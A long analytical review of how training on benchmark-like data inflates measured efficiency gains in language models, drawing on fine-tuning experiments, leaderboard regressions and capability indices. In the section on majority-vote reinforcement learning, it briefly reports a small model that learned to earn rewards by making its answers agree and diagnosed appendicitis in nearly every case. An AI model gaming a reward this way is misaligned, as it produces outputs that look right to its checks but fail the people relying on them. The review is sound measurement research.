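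At equal compute, newer models also led on two newer tests, GPQA and MuSR. GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, restricts access to reduce leaks, and MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning, was too recent for much contamination. After every model was trained on multiple-choice questions, the lead on both tests shrank to 0.2 points or less.

The argument is less complete for GSM8K, which has no alternative format in which the gap disappears without fine-tuning. The evidence comes from fine-tuning alone, so it can't rule out that near-duplicates of test questions contribute to the gap.

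### The effect on estimates of efficiency

Equal preparation changes which developers look efficient. The Pythia models, from 2022, were trained on text that probably contained little exam-like material. They all score at chance on MMLU, so a researcher comparing raw scores would conclude that extra compute had not helped. Qwen 1.5, from 2024, had instruction data in its pre-training and appears far better. After fine-tuning on the same task data, Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 all follow nearly the same curve of score against compute. Across the 56 models, fine-tuning moves the average model 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one model moves 21.

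To measure progress over time, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted the highest accuracy that any model had reached with a given amount of compute or less. They drew one curve for the older models and another for all models, then measured the area between them. Giving every model the same task preparation reduced this area from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K.

The area combines a difference in accuracy with a distance on a logarithmic scale of compute, so a sixfold smaller area doesn't mean the efficiency gain was six times too large. If the two frontiers cover the same range of scores before and after the adjustment, the *logarithm* of the compute multiplier shrinks sixfold. A measured multiplier of 36 would then fall to 1.8, and a multiplier of 4 would fall to about 1.3. This conversion is approximate because the real frontiers also change shape after fine-tuning.

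The researchers also measured how task preparation changes the point of emergence, the compute at which models first score above chance on MMLU. They tested only the older models, at several stages of fine-tuning.

| Practice examples | Compute at which scores leave chance (FLOP) | Variation in scores explained by a straight line in log compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 80% |
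| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 91% |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 95% |

With 64,000 examples, the compute needed to score above chance fell about 23-fold (17-fold using the rounded figures of 10²² and 6 × 10²⁰). The examples contain about 20 million tokens, and training on them takes less than a ten-thousandth of the pre-training compute for a model near the original threshold. A study that sets its threshold just above chance could therefore report a roughly twentyfold efficiency gain between models without this practice and models with it. The effect should be smaller at higher thresholds, because models trained with more compute can already answer in the required format.

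In the same period, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied this shift as a way to forecast what larger models will be able to do. They worked with partly trained versions of one model series, OpenLLaMA, at three sizes, and used each version's prediction error in place of compute. Fine-tuning moved the point of emergence towards weaker models, and more fine-tuning data moved it further. They described the relationship as

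E(D) = k × (log D)^a + b

where E is the prediction error at which scores leave chance, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, a and b are constants. By fitting this to the smallest model and extrapolating back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, they could predict when larger models would leave chance without fine-tuning. The forecasts worked up to about four times the compute ahead on MMLU and GSM8K, but only about twice ahead on two other tests. These models all came from one developer and shared one dataset, so a difference in release date or design can't explain the shift.

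Snell and colleagues also compared this series with a second version of OpenLLaMA that differs only in its training data. At equal prediction error on ordinary web text, the second version began scoring above chance on MMLU earlier. They take this as evidence of better data, but it could equally mean that the data looks more like the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that many datasets with a reputation for quality resemble the tests in this way, and point out that the filter used to build DCLM-Baseline took a popular post-training dataset as its example of good text.

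### Whether fine-tuning hides real differences

A critic could object that heavy fine-tuning hides differences in the quality of models' pre-training. If the practice data contained everything a test requires, all models would score similarly, and the comparison would not show a developer's real advance in pre-training.

Scores after fine-tuning still depend strongly on pre-training compute. The regression explains 94% of the variation in MMLU scores before fine-tuning and 99% after, and 90% and 96% for GSM8K. So the practice data did not compensate for a smaller training run. It's harder to say whether it compensated for worse data in a run of the same size, and the results differ between the two benchmarks.

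*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* reports that the practice set for MMLU consists largely of reading comprehension. It therefore can't supply many of the facts needed to answer the test questions. The gap between newer and older models also nearly vanishes under cloze scoring with no fine-tuning. Both results suggest that the newer models had little more knowledge than older ones with the same compute.

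GSM8K tests arithmetic reasoning, and 200 million tokens of worked problems could teach an older model some of that skill. The newer models may have learned it from mathematics in their pre-training. In that case their lead was a real difference in ability, and equal preparation removed it by teaching the older models too. The experiment shows that a developer could add this ability with little compute at the end of training. The GSM8K gap is therefore irrelevant to an estimate of the compute needed after equal preparation, even if it reflected a real difference in skill.

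Poor fine-tuning settings could also have limited the newer models' scores. At the standard learning rate, fine-tuning lowered the scores of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and several other newer models, so the researchers used a rate ten times lower for them. They then repeated the MMLU experiment but deliberately favoured the newer models by giving each one the best of five learning rates, while the older models kept their original settings. The estimated difference moved from 0.5 points in favour of the older models to 0.5 points in favour of the newer ones. This convincingly addresses the concern for MMLU, but the researchers didn't repeat the search with the mathematics data, where a difference of a few points would be easier to miss.

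Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues need two further assumptions to conclude that practice *caused* the newer models' lead. The first is saturation, meaning that practice stops helping beyond some amount and that the fine-tuning brings every model to that point. Otherwise the newer models would still benefit from having had more practice in total. The second is that practice after pre-training has much the same effect as similar data mixed into pre-training, which the success in recreating the gap with older models supports. Their evidence for saturation is that older models catch up, but this is weaker support because it is also the result they want to explain.

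Under these assumptions, they divide the newer models' lead into a part due to practice and a part due to everything else. Practice accounts for 7.1 points on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K. The remainder is −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). Neither remainder is statistically significant. But within two standard errors, the newer models could still have a real lead of up to 1.4 points on MMLU or 6.4 on GSM8K, which is about a third of the original GSM8K gap. The MMLU result is therefore much stronger evidence of no difference than the GSM8K result.

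Comparing models at equal compute also leaves out one improvement in the newer models. Llama 3 8B used about 7 × 10²³ FLOP and Llama 2 70B about 8 × 10²³, and their scores nearly match. But Llama 3 8B was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with about 29 for Llama 2 70B. Scaling laws imply that training such a small model on so much text uses compute less efficiently than dividing it more evenly between parameters and tokens. Llama 3 8B kept up anyway, so something else in its data or training had probably improved. It is also much cheaper to run. The researchers mention this but don't estimate the size of the hidden gain.

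Equal preparation also reduced the newer models' lead by less on harder benchmarks, including the two that Mertens and colleagues use in their regressions. The lead fell by only 19% on MMLU-Pro, to 2.4 points, and by 33% on the hardest MATH problems. Both remaining gaps are statistically significant. The practice data may have been a poor match, since most of its questions had four options, while MMLU-Pro's have up to ten, and it had less mathematical notation than MATH. When the researchers cut the MMLU-Pro questions to four options, the remaining gap shrank to 1.6 points and was no longer statistically significant. But the newer models may also have been somewhat better at difficult problems, and these results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

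The newest models in the sample date from June 2024, and none of its post-cutoff models has more than 20 billion parameters. The study therefore covers the period when developers first added exam-like data to pre-training. It can't show whether the same explanation holds for later reasoning models or for the largest models of any period after 2023. If nearly all developers now use such data, training on it may also explain less of the gap between one year's models and the next than it did in 2024.

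### Rankings across 24 benchmarks

Developers prepare their models for some benchmarks more than others. If this distorts scores, it should also make benchmarks disagree about which models are best. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this with 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model separately for each of 24 benchmarks, using up to 50,000 examples from that benchmark's training set, and kept the best result from three learning rates, which gave 1,464 fine-tuned models.

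They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without preparation, the average τ between benchmarks was 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs. With preparation, it was 0.76, or about 88% of model pairs. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. Even the two mathematics tests agreed only moderately before fine-tuning, with a τ of 0.55, which rose to 0.84 afterward.

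After every model receives the same preparation, a single factor explains most of the differences between them. Zhang and colleagues calculated the weighted combination of the 24 scores that captures the most variation between models. It accounts for 70% of the variation in the raw scores and 86% after fine-tuning, and among Qwen models alone the share rises from 74% to 93%. Models with more pre-training compute score higher on this combination. Scores after equal preparation are therefore a better basis for estimating general capability than raw scores, which also reflect which tests each developer chose to practise for.

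The study also provides evidence on whether fine-tuning hides real differences between models. The researchers measured how well each model predicted text from 2025, which none could have seen in training. Among base models, rankings on this measure before fine-tuning agreed well with benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. Fine-tuning therefore seems to make benchmark scores reflect something the models had already learned. For instruction-tuned models, the average τ was only 0.51, probably because instruction tuning makes models worse at predicting ordinary text.

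Differences in subject knowledge may also persist. After fine-tuning, the base models' GSM8K ranking agrees better with how well they predict question-and-answer pages from Stack Exchange (0.82) than with how well they predict Wikipedia articles (0.66). If fine-tuning had erased the effects of pre-training data, the choice of text to predict should matter less.

Zhang and colleagues aimed to compare rankings, not to estimate a rate of progress. After equal preparation, rankings could match perfectly across benchmarks whether or not newer models were more efficient. Their choice of tests also favours the method somewhat. They excluded six benchmarks because of anomalies in fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve, and only two of the remaining 24 require the model to write out an answer. They recommend in one abstract that equal preparation become a default part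 of benchmarking, but in the published paper they describe it as a complement to ordinary testing, because a user who doesn't plan to fine-tune a model needs to know how it performs as released.

### Preparation without a training set

Many newer benchmarks have no training set, and for reasoning tests the choice of substitute data affects the result. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* reports an experiment that fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on 1,000 examples from each of four public collections of reasoning data in turn. The model's accuracy on MATH500, a sample of 500 MATH problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. Giving every model the same data is not enough to make a comparison fair, because one dataset may suit some models better than others.

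Their alternative is to prepare each model on the test questions themselves, without using the answers. It has two stages:

1. The model practises on a single question with a known answer. It writes 32 attempts at a time, and reinforcement learning makes the kinds of attempt that reach the correct answer more likely. This teaches the model what form an answer should take.
2. The model then attempts the test questions, again 32 times each. The most common answer to a question stands in for the correct one, and the model receives a reward for each attempt that agrees with it.

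To check whether practising on test questions made the scores misleading, the researchers prepared several models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. The models scored almost as well on the unseen half, so they had not merely adapted to particular questions. The choice of the single worked example changed the MATH500 score by less than a point.

The method had similar benefits to ordinary fine-tuning. The correlation between model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics test, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. For one small model on GSM8K, preparation and testing together took 6.6 times as long as testing alone, compared with 32 times as long with the fine-tuning data that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used.

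The researchers then gave reasoning models the same preparation. Published scores for fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B are on average 27 points higher than those of the base model, but the gap almost vanished once all of them had been prepared the same way. On MATH500, the gap between the base and a fine-tuned version of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters shrank even more, from 49 points to 6, as the base version rose from 0.6% to 40.5%. Models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, kept a consistent lead, so learning from a strong teacher seems to add something that this preparation doesn't.

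The paper concludes that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. That may be too strong, because the second stage is several hundred steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, much like the training some of the fine-tuned versions had already had. The base models may have caught up by learning to reason better, in which case the gains were real but easy to reproduce. Snell and colleagues similarly leave open whether ordinary fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has or helps to create one.

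The comparison also provides little evidence about progress in pre-training. Each base model and its fine-tuned versions share the same pre-training, including any targeted mathematics data, so giving every model the same preparation can't show what that data contributed. The original gaps are based on scores from other papers with their own test settings, which may account for some of the change. In their own tests, the researchers limited answers to about 3,000 tokens, which could lower the scores of models that reason at greater length.

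The method does appear useful for specialised tests that developers have had little reason to target. On a benchmark of diagnosing hospital patients from their history, examination findings and test results, the medical model MedGemma-3-4B's score rose from 69.4% to 86%. Two general-purpose Qwen3 models reached about the accuracy of human doctors. Raw scores would have underestimated what these models could do with little additional training.

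Learning from majority votes showed a weakness on the same benchmark. When the researchers skipped the worked example, a small Qwen model learned to earn rewards by making its answers agree with each other, and it diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93% of them. The method is also unsuitable for programming tasks, because two correct programs can look quite different and agreement between attempts is a poor sign that either one works.

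## Efficiency estimates from models already released

Preparing models equally for a benchmark requires access to their parameters and enough computing power to fine-tune them. Estimates of the rate of progress usually cover hundreds of models, many of them closed or very large, so researchers use published scores instead. How much benchmark targeting distorts these estimates depends on which models and tests researchers include and what computing power they leave out of the total.

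### A regression on 809 models

Mertens and colleagues collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face tested open models under uniform conditions. In their regression of MMLU-Pro scores, the period effect, which they call shared progress, is equivalent to using 7.5 times as much compute. That is about 3.4× a year, measured between the midpoints of the first and last periods.

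The data understates the compute used for fine-tuning. Only 211 base models underlie 770 of the leaderboard entries. When Mertens and colleagues had no token count for a fine-tuned version, they used the count of its base model. Anyone who fine-tuned a base model on exam questions and uploaded the result could therefore add a model that looked more efficient, with no extra training tokens recorded.

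The timing of the shared progress fits a one-time change in training data. Compared with models from before October 2023, the log-odds at equal compute are 0.70 higher for models from October 2023 to June 2024 and 0.69 higher for models from July 2024 onwards. The whole gain therefore came between the first two periods, close to November 2023, the date that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used to separate older models from newer ones.

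Better general data could have arrived at the same time as the targeting, so the timing doesn't prove that targeting caused the jump. Preparing the models equally removed nearly all of the newer models' lead on MMLU, but only 19% of it on MMLU-Pro, the test used in this regression. If practice also accounts for 19% of the logarithmic gain here, the inflation factor is about 1.5, and the gain falls from 7.5× to 5.1×. The true share could be higher, because the practice questions in that experiment were a poor match for MMLU-Pro.

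The estimate of shared progress also varies greatly with the sample. Mertens and colleagues repeated the regression for ten major developers and then split those developers' models at the median training compute. The last column shows their coefficients as compute multipliers.

| Sample | Models | Slope on compute | Gain in log-odds by the last period | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 7.5 |
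| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 2.2 |
| Major developers, less compute | 61 | 1.10 | 0.26 | 1.7 |
| Major developers, more compute | 61 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 51 |

The gains in the second and third rows are not statistically significant. If targeting mainly lifted small models, the gain in log-odds should be larger in the third row than in the fourth, but it is smaller. However, each half contains only 61 models, and the compute figures for many of the largest are outside estimates. The 51× figure is also high largely because the slope in that group is flat. These results give little support to any single rate of shared progress, with or without a correction for targeting.

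### Mathematics, Microsoft and the cheapest models

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on the hardest MATH problems, where shared progress rises to 11×. They also measured how much models from the same developer differ after accounting for compute and release period. A model at the 90th percentile of efficiency uses compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th percentile on MMLU-Pro, and 186 times as effectively on MATH. They suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics, which would explain both the faster progress and the wider spread. A developer that releases a general model and a mathematics model of the same size would produce such a spread even if the mathematics model's skill were entirely real.

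Their suggestion does not extend to Microsoft, whose models use compute 60.5 times as efficiently on MMLU-Pro as those of small developers. The figure for DeepSeek is only 2.3. Mertens and colleagues attribute these differences to proprietary technology, which they define to include datasets, fine-tuning methods and teacher models as well as engineering skill. Benchmark targeting plausibly explains part of Microsoft's advantage, because its Phi models learn largely from textbook-style text. But that inference is based on the kind of data Microsoft used, and the regression can't separate the benefit of generally better data from the benefit of data that prepares a model for the benchmark.

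The paper's threshold estimates are more vulnerable to uncounted compute than to benchmark targeting. Among major developers, the compute needed for 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Google had already fine-tuned Flan-UL2 on the Flan instruction collection, so it too had been trained to answer questions. Minitron's compute is only enough to train a model of its size on about 100 billion tokens. Nvidia needed so few because it cut down a 15-billion-parameter model and trained what remained to imitate the original. Minitron's figure excludes the roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP used to train that original, which is nearly six times as much as Flan-UL2 took.

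A developer can make this saving only if it already has a suitable large model. Mertens and colleagues attribute roughly half of the 50-fold fall to shared progress and half to differences between companies. The half attributed to company differences depends on Nvidia's estimated efficiency, which may largely reflect this way of making small models.

When they include small developers, the fall is nearly 8,000-fold. They don't identify the models behind that figure, so readers can't check how much of it comes from targeted data.

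### How much targeting matters at the frontier

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the performance of the best models to compute. Llama 2 70B, the leading model in their first period, scored 30.2%. GPT-4.5, the leading model in their last, scored 84.6% with roughly 5,000 times the compute. The rise is 2.5 in log-odds. Compute adds 2.9, shared progress adds 0.7 and the difference between developers adds 0.3, while GPT-4.5's low efficiency for an OpenAI model subtracts 1.3.

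Even if all the shared progress came from targeting, compute would still be the main cause of the rise. The result is more sensitive to the slope. With the 0.47 slope for models above the median compute, the same increase in compute contributes only 1.7 of the 2.5. The figure for GPT-4.5's compute is also an outside estimate, which Mertens and colleagues describe as very uncertain.

Ho and colleagues reach a different answer using a scale that combines 38 benchmarks. They find that frontier capability rises by 0.55 units a year and that better methods would add about 0.3 units a year even if compute were held fixed. On these estimates, more than half the improvement would come from something other than compute.

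Part of the disagreement comes from reasoning models. Mertens and colleagues exclude them because their dataset lacks the compute models use when answering. When they add ten reasoning models, compute explains less of the progress at the frontier but remains the largest factor. On the combined scale, by contrast, every model that set a new record after October 2024 is a reasoning model.

### When averaging over benchmarks removes targeting

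Ho and colleagues predict the score of model m on benchmark b as

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ is the S-shaped logistic curve, C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b determines how steeply scores rise. They fit all three sets of values at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models.

If every developer uses training data that targets a benchmark equally, the fit lowers the benchmark's difficulty, D_b, and comparisons between models don't change. If one developer targets one benchmark, most of the effect remains as an unexplained error on that score. But if a developer targets most of the included tests, or a skill common to them such as answering lettered questions, the fit raises C_m, which makes the effect indistinguishable from a general improvement.

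There are 38 benchmarks in total, but the average model has scores on only about seven, so its capability estimate averages over few scores. Suppose targeting makes a model look 0.2 units more capable on each benchmark it affects, and the fit weights all seven equally. The model's estimated capability then rises by about 0.03 units if targeting affects one benchmark and by the full 0.2 if it affects all seven.

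To convert capability into compute, Ho and colleagues use

C_m = k × ln(compute) + b

where b represents the quality of the model's methods and data. They estimate k from three generations of Llama models, assuming that each generation used a single recipe. The average is 0.168. In the example, targeting one of seven benchmarks then has the same effect as 1.2 times the compute, and targeting all seven has the same effect as 3.3 times. Among frontier models, b rises by 0.297 a year, which gives their estimate of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×. The range across the three generations is 1× to 50×.

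Much of that range comes from the unexplained flat slope of Llama 3.1. Data that helped small models more than large ones would flatten the slope, but nobody has tested whether that happened here.

They exclude distilled models, which probably removes some of the most heavily targeted small models and so gives some protection against targeting. That protection is incomplete because developers don't always disclose distillation.

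The errors in individual predictions show where models specialise. Claude models do better than their general capability predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and worse on GeoBench, a test of recognising locations in images. Gemini models show roughly the reverse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic puts more effort into code and Google DeepMind more into images. A model that specialises in code may be just as useful on code outside the benchmark, so these errors measure uneven ability but not how much of it comes from benchmark-targeted training.

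Epoch AI now maintains the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards, and uses developer-reported scores for the other 14, including MMLU, GSM8K, ARC and HellaSwag. It requires at least four scores per model and uses the best result on each benchmark when a model has been tested under several settings.

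The index is therefore more reliable for some models than for others. A recent frontier model may have scores on long programming tasks, office work and puzzles, and practice with exam questions should help little on most of these. A small or older model could be included in the index with four developer-reported scores on familiar exams. Catch-up estimates depend on small models, so benchmark targeting can distort them more than it distorts frontier estimates from the same index.

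### The faster catch-up estimates

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Aaron Scher gives two estimates of how fast the required compute fell from 2023 to 2025. One is 16× a year, which halves it every 2.9 months, and the other is 60× a year, which halves it every 2 months. Taking other studies into account, he expects it to fall by about 20× in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

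Several of the ten benchmarks in his index, which comes from the testing company Artificial Analysis, involve agentic tasks, in which a model uses software tools over many steps. Scher acknowledges that almost nobody trained models for such tasks two years earlier, but he defends using the index, arguing that people care about what models can do now. The index is reasonable for predicting the cost of current uses, but it exaggerates how much more efficient training has become in general.

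Scher also accepted Rohin Shah's objection about benchmark tuning as an important limitation. The two made similar forecasts of how fast the compute needed for a given score would fall, but they disagreed about how much of that fall to count as real progress. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored about 66 with 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in September 2025. Scher predicted that a year later a model would score 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold reduction, and Shah predicted 3 × 10²³, a 13-fold reduction. Shah added that he expected such a forecast to overstate real catch-up progress.

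Targeting alone is unlikely to reconcile Scher's rates with the older estimate of 3× a year. To turn a true rate of 3× into a measured 16×, targeting would have to inflate the estimate by a factor of 5.3 each year, or 28 over two years. In the BETR experiments, choosing web pages to resemble benchmarks gave a 1.8× advantage over a good general filter. Correcting for that much inflation over two years would reduce the annual rate from 16× to about 12×. Correcting for a factor of 3.6 over the same period would reduce it to 8.4×. Practice can raise measured efficiency twentyfold when scores are near random guessing, but such gains are much harder to find at higher scores.

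The choice of index changes the estimate by a similar amount. When Ho and colleagues used their own scale to track the models trained with the least compute, their central estimate was 10× a year, with results from 2× to 400×. Their scale adjusts for the difficulty of each test, while the Artificial Analysis index averages the scores, so some of the gap between 10× and 16× may come from how capability is measured.

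### Epoch AI's review and the comparison with GPT-3

In the 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the lead author of the combined scale, gives a best guess that training efficiency improves 10× a year. That guess covers all training compute, including post-training, for which there is little public data. Benchmark tuning makes him only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models generalise to some extent.

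Ho finds it reassuring that different approaches all point to gains of several times a year, but their agreement is weaker evidence here because the approaches can share a bias. Although a regression and a line through the models that used the least compute make different statistical errors, if both use scores on MMLU-Pro or similar tests, increasing preparation for those tests biases both in the same direction. The 2024 regression on word-prediction error is more independent and gives a lower estimate of 3× a year.

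Ho also compares two OpenAI models, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. Both used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU. Ho uses the scores of OpenAI's other models that don't use reasoning to estimate how much compute the difference corresponds to, and gets an efficiency improvement of 2× to 5× a year.

MMLU came out after GPT-3, so OpenAI could not have trained GPT-3 for it. By 2025, multiple-choice exam questions were a common part of training data. The newer model also writes out its reasoning before answering, and it may have learned from a larger OpenAI model. Each of these differences would make the estimated gain in training efficiency too large.

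The slope probably introduces the opposite error. OpenAI's larger models also tend to be newer, so their higher scores reflect better methods as well as more compute. Crediting the whole increase to compute makes the slope too steep, which understates how much compute the gap between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b is equivalent to.

An inflation factor of 3.6, spread over the five years between the two models, would lower the range to about 1.6× to 3.9× a year. Even a factor of 20 would leave 1.1× to 2.7× a year. This comparison is therefore fairly strong evidence that benchmark-targeted training data doesn't explain all of the improvement, but much weaker evidence for a rate near 10× a year.

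### Whether the same compute now buys higher scores

If efficiency improves across the board, the best score available at a given training compute should rise on every test. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, examined this on six benchmarks, using about 5,000 existing model evaluations and more than 2,000 new ones. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that 98% of fine-tuned models fall below. They describe this boundary with an S-shaped curve:

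boundary = y₀ + L × σ(a + β × log₁₀(compute))

where y₀ is the lowest level of the curve, L is its height, and a and β set its position and steepness. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the boundary is 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on the hardest MATH problems.

They fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, using periods of about three months between mid-2024 and March 2025. On MMLU-Pro and three other tests of knowledge and reasoning, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, a test of following instructions, more of the newer models scored above the curve.

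A three-month comparison can easily miss steady progress. At the older literature's rate of 3× a year, efficiency improves by about a third in three months. With Mertens and colleagues' slope, that raises a score of 50% by only about two points, so a boundary can look stable from one period to the next.

The newly evaluated models extend the test to March 2026, a year after the leaderboard closed. On every benchmark except MATH, the old boundaries still lie above nearly all of these models. If efficiency had improved 10× a year, a score of 50% at fixed compute should have risen to about 69%. MMLU-Pro shows no such shift, which is hard to reconcile with rapid general progress but agrees with Mertens and colleagues' regression, in which shared progress stops after the second period.

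However, the result mostly concerns pre-training and ordinary fine-tuning. The leaderboard scores MMLU-Pro by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, so the model can't work out a problem in writing. Scher's index allows this, so some of the progress he measures may come from reasoning models and would not show up in the leaderboard's scores.

On MATH, the boundary moved mainly among models with high training compute and barely moved among those with low compute. If developers had used targeted mathematics data mainly to improve small models, the pattern would have been the opposite. Small models may already have received most of the available benefit before these comparisons began, or reinforcement learning may have become more effective on stronger base models.

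Zhang and colleagues also estimate the boundary by number of parameters instead of compute. For models with 13 billion parameters, the boundary rises from 3% to 94% on MATH between the earliest and latest dates, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. These gains are compatible with the slow change among low-compute models because a model with few parameters can still use a great deal of compute. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, while training it on 35 trillion, about as many as Qwen3 used, takes 2.7 × 10²⁴. A researcher who tracks the smallest model to pass a test will therefore find faster progress than one who tracks compute.

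Another of their results supports Ho's view that benchmark gains reflect something general. Three combinations of the six scores explain about 95% of the variation between models, and only the first rises clearly with pre-training compute. But any skill that helps on all six tests could also contribute to that combination, including skill at answering test questions gained through practice.

To look for contamination, they compared scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students, with scores on MATH-500, a sample of older competition problems. They fitted

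log-odds of AIME score = α + β × log-odds of MATH-500 score + γ × (1 if released after the competition)

to 90 models. Leaked AIME questions should help only models released after February 2025, making γ positive. They estimate a positive γ, but it is not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The test is useful for detecting leaked questions but is a poor one for targeting. If developers train on large numbers of new competition-style problems, scores on both tests can rise together without changing γ.

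### Estimates that hold the data fixed

Measuring prediction error on ordinary text avoids most of these problems, especially when all the models compared are trained on the same dataset. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with old and new designs in this way. They extrapolated their results to 2023 training runs and estimated an efficiency gain of 3,360× since 2012, or about 2.1× a year.

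Two changes whose benefits grow with compute account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. Replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer contributes 352×, and dividing compute more evenly between parameters and training tokens contributes another 3.7×. At the small scale of the experiments, the combined gain is 7.9×. Adding other papers' estimates for better datasets, models that use only part of their parameters at a time, and better tokenization raises it only to about 76×.

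The large total gain depends on a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with fewer than 30 million parameters and extended the curves to about 10²² FLOP. When they varied the estimated difference in slope between the LSTM and the Transformer by 25% in either direction, the two algorithmic changes still accounted for most of the gain. The sizes of the multipliers are much less certain.

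If this account is right, it helps explain progress at the frontier but makes the fast catch-up rates harder to explain. Frontier developers keep increasing compute, so they benefit from methods that work better at scale. Catch-up estimates track the compute needed to reach a fixed score, which takes smaller training runs over time, and these methods help less in smaller runs. Architecture alone therefore does not explain a 16× or 60× yearly fall in required compute well. Better data, distillation, post-training and benchmark targeting are more likely causes.

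The NanoGPT speedrun offers another comparison with little room for targeting. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error on a fixed collection of web text as quickly as possible. A rough estimate from its results puts training efficiency gains at about 1.6× a year, excluding gains from better training data. Adding data improvements measured on HellaSwag raises the estimate to about 2.2×, but that figure again depends on a benchmark that developers can target.

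Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, directly compare improvements in models and data. They compare moving from GPT-2's design to OLMo 2's with moving from a small collection of web pages linked on Reddit to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered. They say a naive interpretation of their result is that most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from data. Some of that data progress may be implicit targeting, because newer filters like UltraFineWeb's use a classifier to predict which text will improve a model's performance.

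Beren Millidge, in *most algorithmic progress is data progress*, objects to calling everything left over after compute "algorithmic progress". The same caution applies to calling the difference between benchmark-based and loss-based rates "inflation". The difference includes several kinds of real improvement:

benchmark-based multiplier = design × general data × post-training × F

Here "design" includes the training procedure, "post-training" includes help from stronger models, and F is the inflation factor. A loss-based estimate that holds the training data fixed measures only the first term.

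Dividing Scher's 16× by the speedrun's 1.6× would suggest an inflation factor of 10 a year. Dividing instead by 2.2×, which includes gains from better data, gives about 7. Dividing again by Anthropic's informal, unexplained estimate of 3× a year for post-training leaves about 2.4. This is still not a usable estimate of targeting's effect, because the inputs come from different periods, model sizes and tests, and an error in any of them changes the result.

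Loss on ordinary text can also fail to reflect real abilities. Training on worked mathematics may teach a model to solve equations while barely improving its predictions of newspaper articles. A loss-based estimate would then show almost no progress, even if the model could solve equations in any format.

Similar rates can also be misleading, because the estimates may measure different things. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, compares three estimates with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. Two concern training and the third concerns the cost of running models. He considers both training estimates misleading, for different reasons, and attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation.

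## Whether the gains carry over to new and untargeted tests

A benchmark score can rise because a model has learned a useful skill or because it has had practice with that benchmark. Researchers can separate the two by testing models on questions their developers could not prepare for. If targeted data raised general capability, models trained on it should keep their advantage on these questions.

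### What each kind of test can show

An altered test keeps the public benchmark's problems but changes their wording or numbers. A newly written test has different problems of the same type and difficulty. An untargeted test measures something the developer was not preparing the model for.

| Test | What it suggests if the gain disappears | What remains possible if the gain survives |
|---|---|---|
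| Altered problems | The model memorised wording or answers | It learned how to solve these particular problems |
| New problems of the same type | It learned the published problems | It practised only this type of problem |
| Untargeted tasks | The gain is limited to the targeted type | Other untargeted tasks may not benefit |

A model trained on millions of synthetic word problems should also do well on newly written ones. That result would rule out leaked test questions as the main cause of its score, but the model could still be much weaker at everything else. The drop in score on new problems of the same type therefore measures only part of the inflation factor.

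### New problems written to match GSM8K

The best-known newly written test is GSM1k, which Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. The data company Scale AI commissioned its 1,205 problems as a counterpart to GSM8K. Human annotators wrote them without using language models. Before writing each problem, they saw three GSM8K problems that took a given number of steps to solve, and they had to write a new one that took the same number. A second group solved every problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded about a third because the two answers differed. They removed others to keep the answers about as large as those in GSM8K.

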